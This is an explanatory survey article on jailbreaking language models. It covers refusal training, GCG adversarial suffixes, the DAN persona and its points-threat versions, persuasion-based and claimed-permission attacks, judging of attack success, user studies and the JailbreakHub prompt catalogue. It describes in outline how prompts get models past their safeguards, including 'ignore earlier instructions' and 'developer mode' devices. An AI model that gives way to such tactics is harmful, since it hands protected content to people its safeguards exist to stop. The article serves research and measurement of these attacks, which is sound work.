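# Manual and automatic jailbreaking of language models, and why safety training can be bypassed

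## Safety training, refusals and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request that it refuses when a user asks plainly. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers train them to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and other harms. Soon after ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022, users found that they could get answers to refused requests by rewording them. They wrote these prompts by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that automates the process by adding a string of text to the end of the request and altering the string piece by piece until the model answers. The program's success is harder to explain than that of handwritten prompts, because a story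 or role-play gives the request a new context, while the program's string is often gibberish to a human reader and leaves the request unchanged.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁…xₙ). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At any temperature above zero, the same message can produce different replies.

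The first tokens of a reply strongly affect whether the model refuses, because every later token depends on them. A reply that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that begins "Sure, here is" usually goes on to answer. Many automatic searches therefore try to make such an affirmative opening likely.

Chat software wraps the user's message in a template consisting of the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the sequence from that last marker. Zou and colleagues point out that the user controls only the text inside the user's turn. Anything a user appends to a request therefore sits directly before the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

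Safety training comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of internet text, some of it objectionable. Developers fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller, selected set of data that includes conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. Both steps adjust the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, so that a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a harmful request, but neither is designed to find and delete harmful information in the weights.

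Evidence from a model with its safety training removed suggests that much of the ability to answer forbidden requests survives that training. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B retrained to remove its safety fine-tuning. Dolphin often gave high-quality answers to forbidden requests. The retraining might have supplied some of that content, but its purpose was to remove refusals.

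The other observation, which needs no retraining, comes from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026). They gave 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to the small open model Llama 2-7B. One reply per request produced no successes. A hundred replies per request, at an ordinary temperature, produced at least one successful answer for half of the requests, according to a model that graded the answers for usefulness; an informal reading by hand put the share at about 42%. This can happen even when each attempt rarely succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the term "probabilistic suppression" for what safety training achieves, as a hypothesis about behaviour and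 not as evidence of what the weights contain.

### Where the definition draws the line

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, formalize jailbreaking. An attack starts with a base prompt P, the harmful request in plain words, and applies a transformation τ to produce a new prompt, τ(P). A judge J, which may be a person or a program, compares the reply with the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the strict sense, a jailbreak occurs when the same unchanged model refuses P but answers the request in P when given τ(P). Chouldechova and colleagues also count changes to system settings, such as how tokens are sampled, as attacks, which a definition limited to inputs would exclude.

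Companies tend to define a jailbreak by the safeguards it bypasses. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, defines it as an unusual way of prompting a model that bypasses the model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. A classifier can block a prompt that would have worked on the model alone, so a blocked attempt against a commercial product does not show that safety training would have stopped it.

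In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer the model is trained to refuse, whereas in a prompt injection a third party plants the instruction and the user may be the victim. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, describes indirect prompt injection as malicious instructions embedded in external content, such as a web page or an email that a model processes for someone else. The planted instruction may be one the model would follow for its own user, such as forwarding a file, which becomes harmful when a stranger orders it. Vulnerability varies widely between models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's tests compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time.

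Fine-tuning that removes refusals changes the model rather than its input, so it is not a jailbreak. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) observes that anyone who holds a model's weights can train its alignment away and so doesn't need adversarial text.

The last exclusion, a request that the model would have answered anyway, has distorted published results. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Some were innocuous, such as a question about how adult websites structure their subscriptions. Of ten prompts listed under political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbade. If a model would have answered a prompt anyway, an attack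 that "succeeds" on it hasn't bypassed a refusal. Repeated sampling also makes it harder to tell whether an attack was needed, because a model that refuses a plain request once may answer it on the fortieth attempt. A fair baseline therefore gives the plain request as many attempts as the attack receives.

In June 2026 this boundary became a matter of public policy. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), researchers at Amazon and other companies reported that they had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 within days of its release and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public. Anthropic conceded only "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the researchers had recast a security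 exercise as an ordinary request to repair code, and that weaker models could find the same flaws. Under the strict definition, this still counts as a jailbreak if Fable 5 refused the undisguised request, regardless of how much harm it enables. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since drafted a system that rates that harm separately. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do.

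### The vocabulary of attacks

A manual jailbreak is one that a person writes and revises by reading the model's replies. The persona prompt DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a famous example. An automatic jailbreak comes from a program that proposes candidate inputs and keeps those that score best. Some methods fall in between, with people supplying a template and a program varying it. An adversarial suffix is text that an attacker appends to an unchanged request to make the model comply. People can write suffixes too, such as an instruction to begin the reply by agreeing, but the term usually refers to the output of a search such as GCG, the algorithm Zou's team introduced.

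How an attacker can search for a jailbreak depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the weights and so being able to compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each number of the input would change a score. Black-box access means seeing only the model's replies, as users of commercial chatbots usually do. Jain and colleagues add a gray-box setting, in which key components such as the model's weights or a detection filter stay secret.

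A jailbreak is universal if it works on many different requests, but there is no agreed threshold for "many". *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. By that measure, FAR.AI's search found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and none on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A null result depends on the search as well as the model, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

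A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model other than the one the attacker used to find it. Transfer matters because an attacker can run a white-box search on a freely available model and find text that also works on a closed one.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of requests, that a specified judge counts as successful. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 50 requests and succeeds exactly once on each, the ASR is 10% by attempt and 100% by request. Most jailbreak studies count requests.

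### From altered images to altered text

Optimisation attacks on language models grew out of earlier work on image recognition. In the early 2010s, researchers found that tiny changes to an image's pixel values could make a classifier mislabel it, even though the image looked the same to a person. To create these altered images, called adversarial examples, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x and uses gradients to choose the δ that most increases the classifier's error. The size of δ is kept below a fixed bound so that the image still looks normal. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations can be enough. Years of work on defences did not achieve full robustness against attackers with white-box access, which gave researchers reason to expect similar weaknesses in language models.

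Gradient-based attacks were at first difficult to apply to text, because an attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness slightly but must replace a token outright. Gradients describe the effect of infinitesimal changes and give only a rough guide to the effect of replacing a token, so the attacker has to test many candidates by running the model on each. The attack by Zou and colleagues used 513,000 model evaluations, and Jain and colleagues estimated that it required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in vision. When models accepted images as well as text, attackers could avoid this difficulty by optimising the pixels instead.

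The other difference is that a change to text can't be too faint to see, because replacing a token puts a different word or fragment on the page. This hardly matters for a jailbreak, because nobody inspects the prompt before the model processes it. Jain and colleagues therefore propose limiting the attacker's computation instead of the size of the change. Visible changes do help a defender who checks for them. In their tests, a simple filter for improbable text caught virtually all the suffixes, though it also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

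### How the judge changes the result

An attack success rate (ASR) is only as accurate as the method used to judge the replies. The simplest method checks each reply for phrases typical of refusals and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists 18 such phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an". The table applies this list to ten invented replies to one [harmful request] and compares the results with those of a judge who decides whether each reply would be useful to the person asking.

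| Replies | Content | Phrase list | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Apology and refusal | Failure | Failure |
| 3 | Refusal in words that the list lacks | Success | Failure |
| 4, 5 | The request itself, reworded | Success | Failure |
| 6 | Disjointed words on the topic | Success | Failure |
| 7 | Cheerful agreement, then a story without instructions | Success | Failure |
| 8, 9 | Specific, correct answer | Success | Success |
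| 10 | Specific, correct answer with a sentence that opens "As an example" | Failure | Success |
| **ASR** | | **70%** | **30%** |

The phrase list counts five worthless replies as successes and misses one of the three real answers. In general, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, the expected ASR equals the judge's true positive rate times the real success rate, plus its false positive rate times the real failure rate. Here that is 2/3 × 0.3 + 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.7.

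Real data show gaps at least as large. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with attacks that translate the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Across the models, the success rate was 96.0% when scored with the phrase list and 2.7% when scored with the usefulness judge. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

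That usefulness judge follows instructions from StrongREJECT, a benchmark by Souly and colleagues in which a language model rates each reply. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply scores the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, phrase matching overstated success by 0.484 on that scale, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012.

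A usefulness judge is sometimes more lenient than other judges. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction. A classifier trained on human preferences gave it a success rate of zero, while the usefulness judge gave it 37.3%. Judges of the same general type also disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. The best, JADES, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and matched the humans on 92.3% of 400 replies. The team that built JADES also compiled those replies, which might have favoured it, but it also led on a second dataset from another team.

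Researchers still use phrase lists because they are free to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a 30-entry list as its primary measure for about 215,000 replies, and also reports results from a language-model judge. Scoring errors matter most when a study ranks attacks against each other, because a judge may make more errors on some attacks than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that nonsense suffixes produce more of the confused replies that judges mistake for compliance, which would inflate the scores of automatic attacks in particular. They recommend that researchers report a judge's error rates separately for each attack and each target model.

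## How people find jailbreaks by hand

A person searching for jailbreaks by hand sends a harmful request and, when the model refuses, guesses which part of the message caused the refusal. They rewrite that part, perhaps by adding a character, a purpose or a fictional setting, and try again. If the new version works, they may post it online, where other users copy and alter it. The developer may then change the model or its filters so that the posted wording fails, and users start again.

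The hard part is guessing why a model refused. When it writes that it can't help with illegal activity, that is a likely reply, but it may not accurately describe what in the message triggered the refusal. Replies also vary by chance, so a person who changes one word and gets an answer may wrongly credit the change. Earlier turns stay in the model's input and affect later replies. A jailbreaker quoted in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) complained that once the model had put werewolves in a story, the only remedy was to undo turns until they were gone. Some users therefore start a new session after a failed attempt.

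### The DAN persona

The persona prompt DAN went through this cycle several times in under two months. Accounts of its origin differ. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, dates the first guide to 15 December 2022 and credits a Reddit user called Seabout. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits a 22-year-old student named Walker, who posted that month as walkerspider.

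Walker had been reading a Reddit forum where users showed one another how to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or discuss politics in the voice of a teenage "mean girl". Others were building deliberately evil versions of the chatbot. Walker told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that he wanted a neutral character that ignored the preset restrictions without being told to produce bad content. He spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt, which told ChatGPT to play an AI free of its usual rules. In that role, ChatGPT named a culprit in the Kennedy assassination and offered opinions on Hitler.

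Within days, users reported that the prompt was failing. ChatGPT still adopted the persona but refused to answer some questions, including ones about covid-19, and reminders to stay in character did not help. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI had blocked the prompt. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but its chief technology officer had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model weekly. The timing fits a deliberate patch, but users could not tell a fix aimed at DAN from a general update.

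Users changed the wording until the prompt worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. When asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough, the user SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February 2023. It kept the persona and added a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 points, lost four for each refusal and would "cease to exist" at zero. Users couldn't carry out this threat, but many reported that it brought ChatGPT back into character.

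Two more versions of DAN appeared on 7 February, according to Vice, and by then OpenAI seemed to have added more filters. When Vice's reporters tried a DAN prompt, ChatGPT accepted the role but refused both of their test requests, so getting a model to speak as DAN did not necessarily mean it would answer. Most public evidence for DAN was screenshots that users chose to share, which leave out the failures.

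Public posting also gave OpenAI free test data, as Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative pointed out to Getahun. Developers have a harder time fixing a jailbreak that its finder keeps private. According to AI Frontiers, outsiders often have no channel for reporting one, and most existing channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements.

### Who searches, and why

While DAN was spreading, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers at Microsoft and Google, an artist, students and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews totalled nearly 27 hours, and many included a live demonstration. Inie and colleagues used a method called grounded theory, in which they tagged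 passages in the transcripts and built an account of the activity from the tags. The method is meant to discover what people do, so the study includes few counts and can't show how common any motive or technique is.

Most interviewees attacked models for fun, often in their own time, and many mentioned curiosity. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI did not have its technology under control. Others hoped for a job or for attention on social media, and a few already worked on corporate red teams, which attack a company's systems to find weaknesses.

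The makers of DAN gave similar reasons. SessionGloomy told Getahun that the project was a fun way to test the filters and see how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he wanted to expose what he saw as political bias in ChatGPT.

All 28 interviewees said they meant no harm. This is weak evidence about jailbreakers in general, because the study recruited people who shared their work openly, and the researchers themselves acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

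The skill the interviewees described was mostly intuition built through practice. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. Most had no organised record of their prompts and results, and many thought they should keep one. One professional red team began with a methodical academic framework but ended up collecting tricks from Twitter, as hobbyists did. One interviewee compared his techniques to a "pile of powders and potions" rather than a "toolbox", because a person usually knows what a tool does.

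### How far beginners get

Since the interviewees were experienced, their success doesn't show how hard jailbreaking is for anyone else. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving 92 people the same task. Each had to request help with a believable fake news story and get the most detailed answer they could from GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Half the participants were "novices", who had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10, and half were "experts", who had rated theirs at 6 or higher. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Participants saw no examples, could make as many attempts as they liked and could stop at any time. The researchers scored the replies by hand.

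Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing in the request unchanged, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. All these attempts failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. Participants succeeded when they gave the request a new context. Most experts borrowed one from existing jailbreaks, often with the same character names. The novices' ideas were more varied, and some novices presented the answer as a way to protect somebody from harm. Every participant who used that approach got at least one detailed reply.

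Experts still got more of the highest-scoring replies and more successes overall than novices, some of whom never got past a refusal. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores (p = 0.12), but with 46 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Nine participants asked ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused. Others asked for a smaller part, such as an excuse or an imaginary scenario, and it usually supplied one.

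These results show that people without special knowledge could jailbreak a widely used model of the time, but they concern a single request of moderate severity. Newer models can take much longer to jailbreak. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every model it tested. For some models, though, the time needed had risen in six months from ten minutes to seven hours, which few casual users would spend.

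### What a person adds to a score

A person who reads the model's reply gets more information from each attempt than an automatic search that gets only a numerical score. The reader can tell whether the topic or the character assigned to the model triggered a refusal, and whether an apparently cooperative answer contains anything useful. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described working backwards from each flaw in the output to the instruction that needed rewriting. Another set up his own test model with a secret answer and an instruction never to reveal it, so he could see exactly when an attack had worked.

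People also supply a prompt's central idea. Yu and colleagues took 766 failed prompts from their user study and had one language model rewrite them repeatedly while another scored the target model's replies. The rewritten prompts stressed that the target model must not refuse, obscured sensitive wording and asked for more detail. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the prompts worked. The other 37 were plain requests of a sentence or two, and the researchers concluded that these needed an extra device, such as a fictional setting. The researchers reported no comparison with sending each original prompt 100 times, so some of the successes may be due more to repetition than to rewriting.

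A person can also change plan during a conversation. One interviewee asked a model how to acquire more paper clips and kept raising the quantity, working towards a plan to convert all matter on Earth into paper clips. He used each reply to judge how much further to go. The user study did not measure this ability because Yu's team told participants to keep each query to a single conversation, so that earlier exchanges would not affect later ones.

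### From set prompts to sustained conversation

By 2026, press accounts of jailbreaking focused on this kind of adaptation. Dnevnik.hr's *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, a Croatian report based on an article in The Verge, describes how jailbreakers moved away from set prompts such as DAN after companies fixed the most obvious weaknesses. Newer attempts often rely on gradual persuasion and emotional steering. Researchers at Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, said they had "gaslit" Claude into producing prohibited material. Its chief executive compared the work to questioning a suspect, as the tester looks for models that give way to flattery, pressure or persistence.

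Valen Tagliabue, who jailbreaks models by hand, studied psychology and cognitive science. According to LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, which draws on a Guardian interview, he uses affection, threats and confusion to push a model past its limits, and reports his successes to the developer. The day after one success, he found himself in tears, and said he had spent hours manipulating something that talked back. To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026) adds that he spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic and had earlier won HackAPrompt, a public contest that drew 30,000 people in a year.

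Specialists like these may not be typical. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* describes an analysis that the security group Cisco Talos published in August 2026, using prompt logs recovered from attackers' devices. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. The methods may differ because a tester like Tagliabue goes after a model's best-guarded content, while many requests useful to a hacker also have legitimate uses in security work.

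The places where people share jailbreaks have also changed. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported in December that Reddit had banned its ChatGPT jailbreak forum and that X had prohibited jailbreaking in its terms. Displaced users were moving to Discord, a chat platform made up of separate group servers. Large groups remain, and To Vima mentions one with almost 9,000 members.

The threat-intelligence firm Open Measures thinks people discover jailbreaking techniques on the anonymous forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging service Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. It thinks they also use X for promotion, with links to the other sites. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the firm's report, called this last point "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

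The *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, another security company, supports the claim about Telegram. ZeroFox saw offers there of jailbreaks for two Claude models. An offer is weak evidence that the product works, and ZeroFox itself calls the jailbreaks "alleged". Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, describes much of the early trade in copied prompts as unverified and often ineffective. All three firms sell intelligence about online threats, so they have a commercial reason to take such chatter seriously.

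### Testing the jailbreakers' explanations

People who jailbreak models by hand usually have a theory of why jailbreaks work. A theory is useful to them if they can use it to predict which prompts are likely to succeed, but many popular explanations don't allow such predictions.

The most common explanation for why jailbreaks work is that the model wants to please the user, but this does not by itself explain why plain requests fail. The Washington Post gave a version of it when it called ChatGPT more of a people-pleaser than a rule-follower. Answering a plain request would also please the user, yet in the study by Yu and colleagues, all 50 people who tried the plain request failed. Unless the explanation specifies when pleasing the user outweighs refusing, it is as consistent with a refusal as with an answer, and only redescribes the jailbreak's success.

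SessionGloomy's theory was that the points game frightened ChatGPT into obeying. If so, removing the threat and leaving the rest of the prompt alone should make the prompt work less often. The success of DAN 5.0 doesn't test this, because the prompt also contained a persona and new wording. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist, told The Washington Post that no fear was involved. In his account, the model was choosing probable next words, and a plausible reply to a death threat is to act afraid and comply. But defiance is also a plausible reply, so his account doesn't predict compliance unless someone states in advance which reply the training text makes more likely.

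Yu and colleagues tested this kind of theory on another persona prompt, the most effective of the 448 they had collected online. They changed one component at a time and measured how often the altered prompt still worked. Renaming the AI character made little difference. Removing either the description of its immorality or the instruction never to refuse cut the success rate by almost half, but shortening those passages reduced it less. If the DAN prompt worked in the same way, jailbreakers who credited its name were mistaken.

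Seven participants in the user study believed that more complex prompts work better. Longer online prompts succeeded more often, but the correlation was only about 0.21, so length accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in success. Longer prompts may also contain more of the components that make a jailbreak work, in which case adding words alone would help little.

Two other theories failed when the researchers tried them. A participant had suggested asking for two harmful answers at once, one much worse than the other, so that the model would choose the lesser evil, but the model refused both. The other suggestion was to move from a harmless question to the harmful one in small steps, and the model refused partway through. Yu's team describe this evaluation as limited, and a more skilled questioner might have got further. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the 2026 accounts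 of gradual persuasion, which describe successful conversations without counting the failed ones.

A more promising idea is that models respond to the same persuasion tactics as people do. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports that research at the Wharton business school suggests this may be true of many such tactics. Psychologists had identified such tactics in people before anyone tried them on chatbots, so researchers can use the theory to predict which prompts should work before seeing any results.

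In the winter of 2022–23, one of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed expected direct commands to ignore instructions to stop working sooner than attacks that exploit doubt about whether a request is appropriate. Dnevnik.hr's history is consistent with his forecast, since it describes companies patching the crude commands and attackers turning to persuasion. The Talos logs are also consistent with it, because a model usually can't check a user's claim to have permission, and the same request may be appropriate from one person and harmful from another.

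## How community jailbreaks were collected and classified

Interviews and screenshots show how particular people wrote jailbreaks, but they reveal little about how many were in circulation or how often they worked. To find out, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected prompts that users had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Their project, JailbreakHub, catalogued 1,405 jailbreaks, and *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) still uses all of them as labelled examples. The success rates that Shen's team measured apply to models no longer in use, but their choices about what to collect and how to group it still affect later work.

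### Fourteen sources

The team collected prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. On two of the Reddit forums, they looked for posts that users had tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas". The third was devoted to jailbreaking, so they considered every post. To find Discord servers, they searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 largest results and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. From the websites, they accepted all FlowGPT prompts tagged "jailbreak", all AIPRM prompts containing that word, and everything on JailbreakChat, which listed only jailbreaks.

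Software extracted the prompts from the posts, and two of the researchers reviewed the results. The team collected 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 (9.3%) counted as jailbreaks. That percentage doesn't measure how common jailbreaks were among shared prompts, because the team took only tagged posts from some sources and everything from others. The largest Reddit forum had more than 163,000 posts and contributed 176 prompts, all of them jailbreaks. FlowGPT contributed 8,754 prompts, including 405 jailbreaks.

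Most of the labels came from the users who posted the prompts. To check them, three people independently labelled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the ordinary prompts. Their agreement was 0.925, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that people can agree on what looks like a jailbreak, but nobody had yet run the prompts. Each entry in the catalogue is therefore a text that somebody presented as a jailbreak, whether or not it worked.

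### Grouping prompts by their wording

Many of the prompts were edited copies of one another. To group them, Shen and colleagues computed the Levenshtein distance between every pair. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common way to convert it into a similarity is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1.

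Edit distance is good at finding copies, but it doesn't take meaning into account. "The dog is asleep" has 17 characters, counting spaces, and "The dog is not asleep" has 21. Inserting "not" and a space takes four edits, so the similarity is 1 − 4/21, or 0.81, although the sentences contradict each other. Turning "The dog is asleep" into "Rex naps" takes at least 14 edits, so the similarity is 1 − 14/17, or 0.18, even though the sentences mean almost the same thing if the dog's name is Rex.

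The researchers linked any two prompts with a similarity above 0.5. That left 0.457% of all possible links, or about 4,500. They then applied the Louvain algorithm, which finds densely connected groups in a network. It starts with every prompt in a group of its own and moves each one to whichever neighbouring group most increases a score called modularity. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single point and starts again. In its simplest form, which counts all links equally, modularity is

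Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups. Here, m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside a group, and d is the number of link ends attached to that group's members. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance, so a high score means that prompts resemble others in their own group far more often than they would by chance.

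The algorithm produced 131 prompt clusters with a modularity of 0.851. Shen and colleagues call them "jailbreak communities", although they are groups of texts, not people. Three other algorithms produced between 127 and 140 clusters, so the count doesn't depend much on the choice of algorithm. The similarity threshold was a judgement call, and a different one would have merged some clusters or split others.

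Only 11 clusters contained nine or more prompts. Shen and colleagues read the prompts in these clusters and named each cluster. "Basic" holds the DAN persona and its close variants. "Advanced" prompts combine several strategies. They order the model to ignore its earlier instructions (which the team calls "prompt injection"), claim that it is running in a special developer mode ("privilege escalation"), explain away its lack of information about this mode ("deception"), and require it to make up any answer it lacks ("mandatory answer"). Here "prompt injection" means the user's own instruction, not one planted by a third party.

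Other clusters take their names from a single device. "Opposite" prompts ask for two replies, one of them from a character who contradicts the other. "Virtualization" prompts set up a fictional world and place the remaining instructions inside it, while "Guidelines" prompts replace the developer's rules with new ones. "Exception" prompts claim that the usual rules don't apply to the present conversation. "Toxic" prompts demand swearing in every sentence. Over 22% of the replies to them were toxic by an automatic measure, compared with 0.01% for "Basic" prompts, though the demand didn't necessarily affect how often the model complied.

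### Who shared the prompts, and how they spread

The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts, about 79% of which shared only one. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that most contributors were amateurs. Commenters often discussed whether the posted prompts worked. But 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each. The most prolific account posted 36 across three Discord servers in 250 days and adapted GPT-3.5 prompts for newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

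Prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. But the "Anarchy" cluster, built around an amoral AI character, started on Discord and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the comments, the researchers found users asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

These dates record when a prompt first appeared in one of the 14 sources, which may be well after someone wrote it. The earliest "Basic" prompt in the catalogue is dated 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the first DAN guide that Know Your Meme lists.

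The study's main finding about platforms has a similar weakness. Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks until August 2023, but websites supplied more than 75% from September, and Shen and colleagues concluded that users had changed their habits. However, the JailbreakChat entries end in May and the AIPRM entries end in June, so by September FlowGPT was the only website still supplying entries. Rapid growth at one site is weaker evidence of a general move away from forums.

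### How well the prompts worked in 2023

To test the prompts, the team chose 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited, such as fraud, malware and political lobbying, and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each. From each of the 11 large clusters, they took five prompts: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest and two at random. They asked each question five times with each prompt, which makes 13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5 = 107,250 samples, and ran the full set on six models. They also asked the questions without a jailbreak, as a baseline.

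The researchers used ChatGLM, an open model and one of the six under test, to judge whether each reply answered the question. With 15 labelled examples, it matched the researchers' labels on 89.8% of 400 replies, compared with 60.5% without examples.

| Model | ASR, plain question | Mean ASR, 55 jailbreaks | ASR, best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
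| PaLM 2 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |
| Dolly | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |

The average jailbreak raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 0.410 to 0.685, and the best one nearly always worked. The jailbreaks made little difference to Dolly, which was not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and answered most of the questions without them.

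The averages combine questions that the models refused with questions they answered even without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks had a large effect on questions that GPT-3.5 usually refused. It answered 0.7% of the plain questions about fraud and 63.2% with a jailbreak, and for illegal activity the rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7%. But GPT-3.5 also answered 96.7% of the plain questions about political lobbying, so there was almost no refusal to bypass. Shen and colleagues describe political lobbying as the category most vulnerable to jailbreaking because its average ASR across the six models was 0.855, but the average was higher without a jailbreak, at 0.93.

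The jailbreaks made the models less likely to help with lobbying. The researchers read some of the replies and found that the prompts themselves were the main cause. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote a detailed reply to a plain request for campaign emails. When the same request followed an "Exception" prompt that had assigned it a sexual role, it stayed in character and refused, saying that writing campaign emails was not its purpose. GPT-3.5's rate of giving financial advice also fell, from 80.0% to 74.6%.

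Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further because users pass them on. Prompts in the large clusters did spread further, reaching an average of 24 accounts over 208 days, compared with two accounts over 42 days for the small clusters. But when the team tested 129 prompts from the small clusters on GPT-3.5, the mean ASR was 0.644, only slightly below the 0.685 for the large clusters. About 27% of the prompts from large clusters succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% of those from small clusters. Effectiveness may have helped prompts spread, but many effective prompts did not spread widely.

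### The November 2023 update

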